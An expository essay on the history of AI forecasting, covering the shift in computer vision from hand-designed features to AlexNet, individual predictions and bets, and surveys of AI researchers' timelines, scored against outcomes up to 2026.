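A digital photograph is a grid of numbers that give the colour of each point. If you photograph a cup twice from slightly different positions and in different light, nearly every number changes. Vision researchers therefore looked for features, which are measurements of an image that stay about the same when the angle or the light changes. From about 2000 to 2012, much of the progress in recognising objects came from better features and better ways of combining them.

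In 1999, David Lowe of the University of British Columbia published SIFT, one of the most successful hand-designed programs for describing images. The program first finds distinctive points, such as corners, that it is likely to find again if the picture is larger, smaller or rotated. It divides a small patch around each point into 16 squares. Within each square it measures how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions, which gives 16 × 8 = 128 numbers that describe the patch. The program measures these directions relative to the main direction of the patch, so the numbers stay nearly the same when the picture is rotated.

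HOG, which Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs introduced in 2005 to find pedestrians, makes similar counts over a whole region instead of around selected points. It divides the region into cells eight pixels wide, counts the directions of the edges in each, and adjusts the counts for the contrast in neighbouring cells. A standing person produces a recognisable arrangement of edges around the head, shoulders and legs. People decided what HOG would measure, and machine learning was used only in the final step, where a separate program learned from examples which arrangements indicate a person.

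LeCun wanted the machine to learn the earlier steps as well. In slides for a March 2009 talk, he asked how a person or a machine could learn good representations "by just looking at the world" (LeCun, 2009). He proposed a stack of trainable stages leading from pixels to edges, parts, objects and whole scenes. This too was a judgement about a method, with no date given, and it proved right.

Vision researchers measured their progress on PASCAL VOC, a benchmark with an annual contest that ran from 2005 to 2012. One version had 20 types of object, such as cats, and 11,530 images for training and development (Brown University course slides, 2017). In the detection task, a program must draw a box around every example of each type. The usual score, mean average precision, is higher when a program finds more objects and draws fewer false boxes.

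By 2012, object detection scores had almost stopped rising. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2014) wrote in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* that performance had "plateaued in the last few years" and that the best systems were complicated combinations of many parts. Their own method used a neural network and scored 53.3%, a relative improvement of more than 30% over the previous best, which implies an old record of about 40%. A researcher who extended the trend from 2010 to 2012 would have predicted another small gain and been wrong, because the trend came from one family of methods that a different family was about to replace.

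### Moravec's forecast from computing power

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, extrapolated computing power instead of benchmark scores. He argued from the 1970s onwards that AI was progressing slowly because its computers were slow, and published his calculation in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998).

Moravec started with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it fairly well. It detects edges and movement in about a million small regions, around ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 computer instructions to do this once for one region, so matching the whole retina would take about a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take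 about 100 million MIPS. He assumed computers would keep getting cheaper at the same steady rate and concluded that cheap machines would reach this level in the 2020s.

The same calculation explained the early failures in vision. For about three decades, Moravec wrote, AI programs typically ran on around 1 MIPS, a thousandth of what he thought a computer needed to match a retina. If he was right, Papert's students could not have succeeded in 1966, however clever they were.

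Events in 2012 fit Moravec's reasoning quite well. The Toronto network ran on two graphics cards made for video games, each rated at about 1.6 trillion arithmetic operations a second. Together they had roughly 3% of the computing power he assigned to the whole brain and about 3,000 times what he assigned to the retina. The comparison is rough because he counted instructions, which are a different unit from the cards' arithmetic operations. Still, someone who followed his argument rather than the PASCAL scores would have expected computer vision to improve greatly once researchers had such machines.

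Moravec was less accurate about what the hardware would do. In *Scientific American* in 1999, he predicted that by 2010 there would be mobile robots as big as people that could dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. That forecast was too early. Fast computers made better vision possible, but people still had to find the methods and collect the data, and he couldn't predict when they would do either from a trend in hardware prices.

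### Resistance before 2012

In early 2012 LeCun, by then a professor at New York University, withdrew a paper from CVPR, the leading computer vision conference, after reading the reviews. The paper described a neural network that labels every part of a scene, for example as road, sky or building. The system had beaten published results on standard datasets and ran much faster than its rivals. In a letter to the organisers that became public, LeCun complained that reviewers at vision conferences were ignorant of methods like his or hostile to them. ICML, a machine-learning conference, accepted the paper a few months later.

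Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton appear to describe the same paper in their prologue, though they say the conference rejected it, on the stated grounds that it used neural networks and so "provided no insight into how to design a vision system". This objection is not a forecast. A scientist who wants to understand how vision works can reasonably find little of interest in millions of learned weights, however well the network scores on a test. But the objection also gave reviewers a reason to discount a network's accuracy, which was the best available evidence of how well the method might eventually work.

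A complaint from one disappointed author is weak evidence of bias, much weaker than experiments on peer review, but others in the field confirm the general picture. Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, wrote in *Feature Learning Escapades* (2014) that many people were sceptical and that such papers had trouble getting into vision conferences. He cited LeCun's letter as the famous example. Jitendra Malik, a senior vision researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, has admitted that he was one of the sceptics. He told Hinton that the vision community would change its mind only if networks did well on the real-world datasets it used.

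The prologue attributes a stronger belief to vision researchers, that simply showing a neural network labelled examples would never solve object recognition in natural images. If they did believe this, their forecast failed within a few years. But the winners of the argument wrote this description afterwards and did not quote anyone, so it is better evidence of the general mood than of what any particular person predicted.

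Some evidence in favour of neural networks was available before 2012. In his *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"* (2015), Jürgen Schmidhuber, who led a neural-network group in Switzerland, disputes the claim that the mainstream had abandoned convolutional networks until that year. His group's networks, running on graphics cards, had won a 2011 contest on recognising traffic signs, performing twice as well as people and three times as well as the nearest competing program. Schmidhuber has a personal interest in the credit, but the contest was public. A vision researcher could still have dismissed the result, since traffic signs are flat, simple and easy to tell apart by design, unlike the objects in a photograph of a kitchen.

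In 2007, as a new professor at Princeton, Fei-Fei Li began to build ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs for most of the nouns in WordNet, a database of English words. In her memoir, *The Worlds I See* (2023), she recalls that a senior colleague told her she had taken the idea too far and advised her to grow with her field instead of leaping far ahead of it. She told the news site Quartz in 2017 that the project had failed to win federal grants.

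The project did look impractical, because Li's students would have needed many years to label the pictures themselves. Li instead used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. According to the Bryn Mawr slides, tens of thousands of workers took two years to label more than three million images. The collection later grew to over 15 million.

Li's colleague was advising her about her career and the size of the project, and made no claim about neural networks. Li had not designed ImageNet for them either. The advice is a clearer case of research conservatism than the reviews of LeCun's paper, because the colleague openly recommended staying close to what the field already accepted. Li went ahead anyway. Princeton employed her while she did the work, Stanford then hired her, and CVPR published the first paper on the dataset in 2009.

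### How AlexNet worked

Alex Krizhevsky, a student of Hinton's, wrote the Toronto network with another student, Ilya Sutskever, and it became known as AlexNet. They entered it in the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs learned from about 1.2 million labelled photographs and then had to sort new ones into 1,000 categories.

AlexNet takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and applies 96 filters to it. Each filter is a grid of weights 11 pixels wide and 11 high, with separate weights for red, green and blue, 363 in all. The program places the filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it and adds up the results. Then it moves the filter four pixels along and repeats this until it has covered the image. A high total means the patch resembles the pattern in the filter.

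The network learned those patterns during training. Its weights began as small random numbers, and the program compared the network's answers with the correct labels and used backpropagation to adjust every weight. By the end, many filters in the first layer responded to edges at particular angles and others to blobs of colour. These filters measured something similar to what the designers of SIFT and HOG had built in by hand.

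Four more layers of filters work on the output of the first, so they can respond to combinations of edges, then to textures and parts of objects. Three final layers combine these responses into a probability for each category. The network has 60 million weights. Krizhevsky and his colleagues found that removing any single layer of filters made the results worse, even though each held no more than 1% of the weights.

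Training such a large network on an ordinary processor would have taken too long. Graphics cards can do many simple calculations at once, which suits the repeated multiplication and addition in the filters. One card had too little memory for the whole network, so Krizhevsky split the network between two cards, which exchanged results only at certain layers. He also set each unit's output to its total if that was positive and to zero if it was negative. Networks with this rule learned several times faster than networks with the older, smoother rule. Training took between five and six days.

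The other danger was overfitting, in which a network memorises its training images and then does badly on new ones. Krizhevsky and his colleagues used two main remedies:

- The program cut random sections out of each training image and sometimes mirrored them, so the network rarely received exactly the same picture twice.
- In a technique called dropout, the program switched off a random half of the units in two of the final layers at each step. No unit could then rely on the presence of particular others.

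The contest's main score was the top-5 error, the share of test images for which the correct label was not among a program's five best guesses. The best results were as follows:

| Year | Entry | Method | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and the University of Illinois (winner) | Features designed by hand | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox (winner) | Features designed by hand | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet, University of Toronto (winner) | Neural network | 15.3% |
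| 2012 | University of Tokyo (runner-up) | Features designed by hand | 26.2% |
| 2013 | Clarifai (winner) | Neural network | 11.2% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet, Google (winner) | Neural network | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet, Microsoft (winner) | Neural network | 3.6% |
| For comparison | Karpathy, labelling by hand in 2014 | Person | about 5.1% |

The winning error rate in 2012 came from averaging the predictions of several networks, some of them trained on extra ImageNet pictures. Without those pictures the error was 16.4%, still almost ten percentage points below the runner-up's.

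The 2012 runner-up did slightly worse than the 2011 winner, so hand-designed features had stalled on ImageNet as well as on PASCAL. Their error had fallen by 2.4 points between 2010 and 2011. At that rate, it would have reached AlexNet's level in about 2015 and ResNet's in about 2020. Two years of results are a poor basis for a trend, but the comparison gives some idea of how surprising the neural networks' results were.

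### What the human score means

Karpathy measured his own error by labelling 1,500 of the test images, after practising on several hundred others. He got 5.1% wrong, according to the organisers' report on the contest. The often-quoted "human" score is therefore that of one determined expert. A second person, who labelled 258 images, got 12% wrong.

StatsChat notes that the network was particularly good at fine distinctions, such as telling dog breeds apart. ImageNet's 1,000 categories include more than a hundred breeds, and most people can't name them all. A program with an error rate below 5.1% has outperformed a careful person on an unusual test that rewards this knowledge, which is a much smaller achievement than matching human sight.

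One successful forecast about this score came from outside the research community, in *amazing progress of computer vision* (2014), a blog post by a9t9, a small company that sells software for reading text in images. The post compared the human error of 5.1% with the best program's 6.7% and predicted that machines would soon overtake people if the progress continued. About four months later, in February 2015, Microsoft researchers reported an error of 4.9%. The forecast was easy, since a program needed to improve by less than two percentage points to pass people, and the error had fallen by more than four in the previous year. Extrapolating the trend had failed in 2012, but it worked once everyone was improving the same kind of network.

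### How quickly the field changed its mind

The organisers discussed the 2012 results at a workshop in Florence that October. The sociologists Dominique Cardon, Jean-Philippe Cointet and Antoine Mazières interviewed vision researchers for *Neurons Spike Back* (2018), a history of the rivalry between neural networks and AI based on explicit symbols. One researcher recalled the result as a blow to ten years of careful tuning and sophistication. Karpathy later wrote that he "did not expect such an astronomical leap" and thought most of the community had not expected it either.

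The audience was impressed but had reasonable doubts. AlexNet put one label on a whole picture, and it wasn't clear that the method would help find and outline several objects. Other laboratories might fail to reproduce the result, and no theory guaranteed that the training procedure would find good weights. Researchers ran their own tests, and within about two years the results were mostly favourable. In 2014, Girshick and his co-authors, who included Malik, showed that a modified AlexNet could find objects far better than the old systems. By 2015 it was hard to get a paper into CVPR without comparing its method with a convolutional network.

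Computer vision researchers would probably have taken longer to accept neural networks if they had merely been loyal to their habits. Malik had said what evidence would change his mind, and when it came, he changed his mind and contributed to the new work. Research conservatism may still have done harm before 2012, because few people worked on networks and those who did had trouble publishing. But ImageNet appeared only in 2009, and graphics cards had become convenient for general calculation only a couple of years earlier. A researcher who said in 2000 that neural networks could not compete on real photographs was right about what anyone could build then. That opinion became outdated in about the last three years before 2012, while most of the field still held it.

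Supporters of neural networks also misjudged how the networks would succeed. When Karpathy worked at Google in the summer of 2011, everyone was mainly excited about unsupervised learning, in which a network learns from pictures without labels. People seem to learn that way, and the internet has far more unlabelled pictures than labelled ones. But AlexNet learned entirely from labelled pictures. When Karpathy returned to Google in 2013, he found people applying large "1980-style" networks to one labelled dataset after another. Hinton and LeCun had been right to keep working on networks with many layers, but they and their colleagues had put much of their effort into methods that AlexNet did not need.

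The supporters of neural networks worked mostly in universities, as their critics did. Hinton was at Toronto, LeCun was at New York University, and Li had moved to Stanford. Hinton and his two students formed a company around the time they won the 2012 ImageNet competition and sold it to Google in 2013, so they became entrepreneurs only after they had the method. Entrepreneurship therefore explains little about who judged neural networks correctly, although willingness to back an unpopular theory clearly mattered.

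Scepticism persisted after 2012 but moved to harder tasks. *Helping robots see the big picture* (Bohannon, 2014), an article in *Science*, reported a joke by the AI researcher D. Scott Phoenix. To see the state of the art in machine vision, he recommended watching a video of a robot making a sandwich. When the robot finally picks up a slice of bread, it drops it on the toaster. Phoenix ran a start-up, so professors were not the only people who doubted the new systems.

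Alan Yuille and Chenxi Liu of Johns Hopkins University made a more general criticism in *Deep Nets: What have they ever done for Vision?* (2018). They accepted that networks did very well on benchmarks, but argued that benchmarks contain only a tiny part of what can appear in the world. Objects can overlap, turn and combine in so many ways that no dataset could include them all. This is a version of the combinatorial explosion that had defeated the programs of the 1960s, and they thought networks in their existing form were unlikely to overcome it. Their paper was mainly a judgement about a method, and it is hard to score as a forecast because someone can always say that a later, better network has a different form.

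### Karpathy's photograph of Obama

On 22 October 2012, a little over a week after the workshop in Florence, Karpathy published a gloomy blog post about a funny photograph of a man weighing himself while Barack Obama, behind him, secretly presses a foot on the scale. *Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"* (Eversberg, 2024) identifies the man as the president's trip director, Marvin Nicholson, and the place as a locker room at the University of Texas.

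Karpathy (2012), in *The state of Computer Vision and AI*, listed what a machine would have to know to understand the picture as a person does:

- The scene contains three mirrors, so some of the people in it are reflections.
- One of the men is Obama, whose face takes up only a few pixels but who is wearing a suit and standing among others in suits.
- Another man is standing on a scale, which is hard to make out, but his posture gives it away.
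- Obama's foot is on top of the scale in three-dimensional space, and is not just near it in the flat image.
- A scale measures force, so the reading will be too high.
- The man on the scale can't see what is happening behind him.
- People are sensitive about their weight, so the number will confuse him when he reads it.
- The people in the background are laughing because they can foresee his confusion.
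- It is funnier because presidents don't usually do this.

A person takes in all of this in about half a second. Karpathy wrote that the programs of the day were competing to put one label on an ImageNet picture or to draw boxes on a PASCAL one. He called the state of computer vision and AI "pathetic" compared with the task ahead. He didn't mention AlexNet. He had worked on neural networks at Google the year before and was joining Li's laboratory at about this time, so he was neither an outsider nor an opponent of the approach.

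Karpathy wrote in the post that the goal was "very, very far" away, a loose forecast with no date or probability. He also made two judgements about methods, which are easier to check. He doubted that much more data and a few training tricks would be enough, because he thought important pieces were missing. He also thought that machines might need bodies to interact with the world and gain years of experience as people do.

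In March 2023 OpenAI announced GPT-4, a language model that could also take images as input. Karpathy, who was working at the company, wrote on Twitter that his colleagues had tried the photograph on GPT-4 and that the model had solved it. He cautioned that his earlier post about the photograph, or something based on it, might have been in the training data, in which case the model could have learned the explanation of the joke from him. The trial was also informal and run by the company that made the model. Showing that GPT-4 could work out such a scene for itself would take new photographs with equally complicated jokes.

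Even with that caution, GPT-4's abilities count against the idea that a machine needs a body, because it learned from text and images. Karpathy's doubts about data look better, because he had also written that a central problem would be obtaining the right training data in the right form. Language models learned from ordinary writing, which contains far more than labelled photographs do about how scales work and why people worry about their weight.

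General models still had clear weaknesses in vision some time later. In *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*, Ramachandran et al. (2026) tested several of them, including OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024 and o3 from 2025, on standard vision tasks. None came close to the best specialised programs, and all did notably better on tasks about meaning than on geometry. This suggests that they would find it easier to recognise the president in Karpathy's list than to judge exactly where his foot is. Newer models may have narrowed the gap.

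GPT-4 came out ten and a half years after Karpathy's post. He didn't say how long he meant by "very, very far", so whether he was wrong depends on how the phrase is read. In the index of his posts, he describes this one as a depressing look at the field, "for those who like to think that AI is anywhere close".

Karpathy had come closer to making a testable forecast in April 2011, when he published the results of sorting pictures by hand from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny images in ten categories. He was right about 94% of the time, and the best programs then were right about 80% of the time. He thought it would be hard for programs to improve on 80%, though they might reach 85 to 90%, but he gave no deadline. In 2015 he added a note that this prediction had been "way off", because the best programs had reached about 95%.

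### The gelato bet

By July 2014 Karpathy had come to suspect that the dream of learning to see from unlabelled pictures "may never be fulfilled", at least in the form that he and his colleagues had intended. Without labels, he reasoned, a program has no basis for treating a face as more important than a corner of the ceiling.

Alexei Efros, a vision researcher at Berkeley, took the opposite view and bet on it. R-CNN, the method in Girshick's paper, had surprised him. It takes a network already trained to label ImageNet pictures and trains it further on the much smaller PASCAL dataset. The ImageNet training helped a great deal, even though the two datasets use very different categories. Efros wondered whether the ImageNet labels mattered or the network had simply benefited from more pictures.

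Efros made the bet with Malik, who co-wrote the R-CNN paper. *"The Revolution Will Not Be Supervised!" (almost) 10 Years Later* (Efros, 2023) gives the terms, dated 23 September 2014. Malik would owe Efros a gelato with two scoops, one chocolate and one vanilla, if a method equalled or beat R-CNN at detection on PASCAL VOC by 23 September 2015. The method could not use any extra human annotations, such as ImageNet labels, for its initial training.

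This is the only statement in the dispute over networks that comes close to a scorable forecast. It lacks only a probability, which we can't infer from the stakes because the published terms don't say what Efros would owe if he lost.

Efros lost, although one of the best early attempts was his own, with Carl Doersch and Abhinav Gupta. They trained a network to predict how two neighbouring patches cut from a picture had been arranged, for example whether one came from above or to the left of the other. A network can do this better for a picture of a cat if it has learned that ears go above eyes. Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) reported the best results so far among methods that used only PASCAL's own annotations. But they presented the paper in December, after the deadline, and networks that had first learned from ImageNet labels were still ahead.

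Read literally, the condition was met by 2017 at the latest. R-CNN's published score was 58.5% on the 2007 version of PASCAL VOC, and Wang and colleagues (2017) reached 63.2% on that version without ImageNet labels, by learning from objects that moved through hundreds of thousands of videos. But they used a newer detection program and a larger network than R-CNN had. Efros had wanted to know whether the labels helped, and they still did, since the same system reached 67.3% with them.

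Two years later the gap had almost closed. In *Scaling and Benchmarking Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, Goyal and colleagues (2019) mentioned the bet and wrote that the hope behind it remained "unfulfilled". They thought researchers had spent too much effort on clever training tasks and too little on using more images. Their networks, trained on up to 100 million unlabelled images, largely matched and sometimes exceeded networks pretrained with labels, including at object detection. By the end of 2019, other methods that used no labels were beating pretraining on labelled ImageNet images on several detection and segmentation tasks.

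Efros's prediction was too early by about two years on the bet's literal terms and by about four on the question behind them. Less than three months before the bet, Karpathy had written that he suspected it might never happen, which was too pessimistic. Both men worked at Californian universities and had seen the same results.

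## What surveys of AI researchers predicted and what happened, 2012 to 2026

The vision researchers of 2012 gave many opinions about methods but few dates, though many other people had predicted when machines would reach human level. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Kaj Sotala published *How We're Predicting AI*, which analyzed a database of 257 predictions about AI going back to the 1950s. They picked out the 95 that said when a machine would match human abilities and assigned each a single median year.

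Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts contradicted one another, and that experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had already failed. Both groups most often predicted that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years. Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to do badly, because people seldom become good at a task without quick feedback, and someone who predicts human-level AI may wait decades to find out whether they were right. They also tested the joke that people always predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, and found no evidence for it.

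### Who counted as an expert

The comparison of experts with non-experts turned out to rest on a mistake. AI Impacts noticed that the public dataset had no column recording whether someone was an expert. It did have a column for how each person made their prediction, and one of the eight possible entries was "expert authority". That entry appeared 62 times and the other entries 33 times combined, exactly the numbers of experts and non-experts in the paper. Sotala agreed that someone had probably misread the column.

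"Expert authority" seems to have covered experts who relied on intuition and non-experts who relied on experts. An expert who gave a model or an argument therefore went into the non-expert group. I. J. Good, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil appeared in both groups. Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the disputed *Life* article of 1970, counted as an expert, but Marcus Hutter, a leading theorist of machine intelligence, did not.

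Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the type of person who made them. "AGI researchers" here are people who work specifically on artificial general intelligence, meaning machines with abilities as broad as a person's.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
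| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The numbers are small, but the groups' predictions no longer look alike. AGI researchers and futurists gave the earliest dates, and people outside all three groups gave the latest. This removes the evidence that AI researchers know no more than anyone else about when AI will arrive. It doesn't show that they know more, because many of the dates are still in the future and people who expect AI soon may be more likely to become AGI researchers.

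### The ten-year estimate for Go

Forecasts about the board game Go were easier to check, because everyone agreed on what it meant to beat the best players. In 2014 *Wired* asked Rémi Coulom, a French computer scientist who had written one of the strongest Go programs, when a machine would win without a handicap. He said maybe ten years, but that he didn't like making predictions.

Coulom's estimate was reasonable given recent results. Programs had beaten well-known professionals in 2012, 2013 and 2014, but each time the program started with four extra stones on the board to even out the game, so the gap between programs and professionals did not seem to be closing. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the European champion 5–0. In March 2016, about eight years before Coulom's date, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1.

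AlphaGo used a form of search that Coulom had helped invent, in which a program explores promising moves and plays out many possible continuations. DeepMind added convolutional networks, the type that had won the ImageNet contest. One network learned to suggest likely moves from about 30 million positions in people's games, then improved by playing against itself. Another estimated who was winning. These suggestions and estimates greatly reduced the number of continuations the program had to explore.

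Anyone who had underestimated neural networks in vision was therefore likely to underestimate them in Go too. Coulom's forecast was also just his own hedged guess, given to a journalist without a probability, though people often cite it as the opinion of the whole field.

### What the surveys asked

Surveys give a fairer picture of a field than individual public statements. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reported a poll that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. They wrote to 549 people, including members of AI societies, participants in specialist conferences and the hundred most-cited authors in the field, and about 170 replied. The median respondent gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. The most-cited authors were more cautious, giving a 50% chance by 2050.

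Müller and Bostrom asked about a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. AI Impacts, which began a longer series of surveys in 2016, set a higher standard, requiring unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also told respondents to assume that no major disaster would interrupt scientific work.

The first of these surveys, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), went to authors at two leading machine-learning conferences, and *Science* news reports and newspapers around the world covered the results. AI Impacts invited authors from the same two conferences in 2022, and from six conferences and journals in 2023 and 2024. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) notes that the questions hardly changed, which makes the surveys easier to compare. AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December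 2024 but did not publish the results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, until September 2026.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% date for machines doing every task | 50% date for automating every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | About 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

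AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the last survey and received 2,052 replies, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site. The analysis covers 1,580 people because AI Impacts had invited some of the others by mistake. Low response rates matter if the people who reply hold unusual views. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues checked for this in 2023 and found, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates. But they could compare only characteristics they knew for everyone, which did not include opinions about AI.

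Each respondent gives three points for an event, such as the years by which it has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each respondent's points and averages the curves. The 50% date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%. It can differ noticeably from the median answer. In 2016 the median answer for automating all labour was 100 years, but the average curve gave a date more than 120 years away.

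None of the predicted dates for high-level machine intelligence has arrived, so nobody can score these forecasts yet. The 2016 respondents expected it in 45 years and the 2024 respondents in 18, so over eight years the expected date moved 19 years earlier, from 2061 to 2042. Most of that change came between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

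When forecasters use all the information they have, new information is as likely to move their estimates later as earlier. A series of revisions in one direction therefore suggests that they were slow to recognise how fast AI was advancing. The evidence for that here is weak, because there were only two substantial revisions, and AI Impacts widened its sample at the time of the larger one. Between 2016 and 2022, the researchers' estimate for when every occupation could be automated had also moved later, from about 2138 to 2164.

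### How the wording changes the answer

AI Impacts asked some respondents for the year in which an event would reach a given probability, and others for its probability by a given year. It assigned the versions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views. In 2016 the first group's median answer gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving within 40 years, while the second group's median probability for the same period was 30%.

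The difference persisted in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, which gives an expected wait of 29 years (until 2051) for respondents who named years and 46 years (until 2068) for those who named probabilities. The published date falls between these dates partly because AI Impacts combined the groups.

AI Impacts had seen the same effect in earlier trials on ordinary people recruited online through Mechanical Turk, so academic training probably does not explain the cautious answers to the second version. Perhaps people asked for a year imagine how the work might go, while people asked for a probability start from a low number because the event seems extraordinary.

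Whether the question is about tasks or occupations makes an even larger difference. In 2023 the 50% date was 2047 for machines able to do every task and 2116 for machines able to do every occupation. A year later the gap had shrunk from 69 years to 56, which is still hard to explain. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every occupation too. AI Impacts made clear that both questions were about feasibility, so slow adoption by employers can't explain the gap.

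The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked in *AI Impacts Survey* whether researchers really expected such machines to exist for generations before they could do every job. He quotes a passage in which Grace and her colleagues say that the answers puzzle them too. The order of the questions may be one cause. Before asking when all occupations would be automated, AI Impacts asked about several particular jobs and had respondents name one that they expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just thought about surgeons or priests may give a later date than someone who has thought about tasks in general.

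This makes it hard to say whether researchers are too cautious or too bold about human-level AI. If machines reach that level in 2060, the 2023 respondents' forecasts will have been 13 years too early on one question and 56 years too late on the other.

Definitions can affect survey answers even more than wording. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on a Romanian technology site, describes an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news outlet Cybernews. In the poll, AGI meant a system that could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% of respondents said it already existed, and another 24% expected it within two years. About 52% said it required a fundamental discovery. The poll is small, but it suggests that researchers who see the same systems disagree about whether AGI exists yet.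 In an AI Impacts survey, the standard is machines that do every task, and few of these researchers would say the systems of 2026 meet it.

### Scoring the short-term forecasts of 2016

In 2016 AI Impacts also asked about 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, winning at poker or writing a school essay. Some respondents estimated how many years it would take for each task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year of deciding to try.

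*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (Levermore, 2023) compares the median answers with what had happened by February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. A laboratory might need a year to build a system after the task became feasible, so Levermore used the forecasts for the date five and a half years after the survey. He counted a task as done only if someone had publicly demonstrated it.

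Levermore estimated how many successes the researchers had expected by giving each task an approximate probability and adding them up:

4 × 5% + 14 × 15% + 6 × 30% + 5 × 55% + 2 × 80% + 1 × 90% ≈ 9

He judged that 10 tasks had been done and was 90% confident that the true number was between 7 and 15. The researchers' prediction of the total was therefore about right.

A total can be correct because errors in opposite directions cancel out. In *Asterisk* magazine in 2023, Scott Alexander counted six forecasts from the same survey that had been too early and six that had been too late. Both counts suggest that the respondents had no strong overall bias toward caution or optimism about these tasks.

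Levermore also calculated a Brier score. He treated each forecast as 10%, 50% or 90%, usually by rounding down, so a task with a 10% chance after three years and a 50% chance after ten counted as 10% between those dates. The rounding penalised the researchers, and he could have avoided it by estimating the probabilities in between. They scored 0.19, which he later corrected to 0.21. In his original analysis, making all the dates 1.5 times nearer or further away gave 0.26 and 0.27 respectively. A shift of 1.2 times gave 0.21 for nearer dates and 0.25 for further ones, so slightly bolder forecasts would have done almost as well.

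Levermore judged that 31% of the tasks had been done. Someone who knew that share in advance and gave every task the same 31% chance would also have scored about 0.21.

The researchers did know something about which tasks would come first. When Levermore randomly reassigned their forecasts to different tasks, the score worsened to 0.31. That was one random draw. The average over all possible reassignments, using his method of rounding, would be about 0.27, which is still clearly worse than the researchers' own score.

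Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than the surveyed researchers expected in writing text and computer code, and slower in playing games and controlling robots. He warned that his judgements were partly subjective and that the researchers' success in forecasting over five years might not carry over to their forecasts about human-level AI.

### What had happened by 2026

AI Impacts had asked another group of respondents how likely each task was to be feasible within ten years, a period that ended in the summer of 2026. The forecasts for composing a song good enough to reach the American top forty show how much the wording can affect a score. Respondents who named years put a 50% chance of feasibility at ten years, but those who named probabilities gave a median of 27.5% for the same period.

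The first answer scores 0.25 whether or not the task was feasible by 2026. The second scores 0.53 if it was feasible and 0.08 if it wasn't. Whether it was feasible is debatable. By late 2025, songs made largely with AI had reached some of Billboard's specialist charts, but people had written or chosen parts of them, and topping a specialist sales chart takes far fewer buyers than topping the main chart.

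Other tasks are easier to judge. The table gives approximate 50% dates from the 2016 survey, and the verdicts are the present author's.

| Task | 50% date | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play new levels of the video game Angry Birds better than the best people | 2019 | People were still beating the programs in the early 2020s | Too early |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | A program called Pluribus beat leading professionals in 2019 | About right |
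| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Robots could fold clothes in demonstrations in 2025, but more slowly than a person | Too early |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | Language models did this for major languages by about 2023 | About right |
| Write readable code for simple algorithms | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex did this in 2021 | Too late by about three years |
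| Write a high-school history essay that gets a good mark | 2026 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 did this by early 2023 | Too late by about three years |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 problems, where the best student had 90 | Too late by about 25 years |

These are only a few clear cases out of 32, so they can't provide an average score, but they fit Levermore's pattern. The respondents were too optimistic about handling clothes and about a game that depends on judging physical movement, and too pessimistic about writing and mathematics. The Delphi panel of the early 1970s, by contrast, had been too optimistic about language.

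The error about the Putnam competition is much larger than the others. Putnam problems are difficult, but they have known solutions. Researchers in 2016 may have thought that solving them required general reasoning, which they expected to be decades away. But language models improved at mathematics long before anyone could credibly say that they did every human task well.

### Famous open problems in mathematics

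The 2024 survey included a harder question about when AI would solve a famous unsolved mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that the median researcher expected this in about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for each. Mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture, by the time of the survey.

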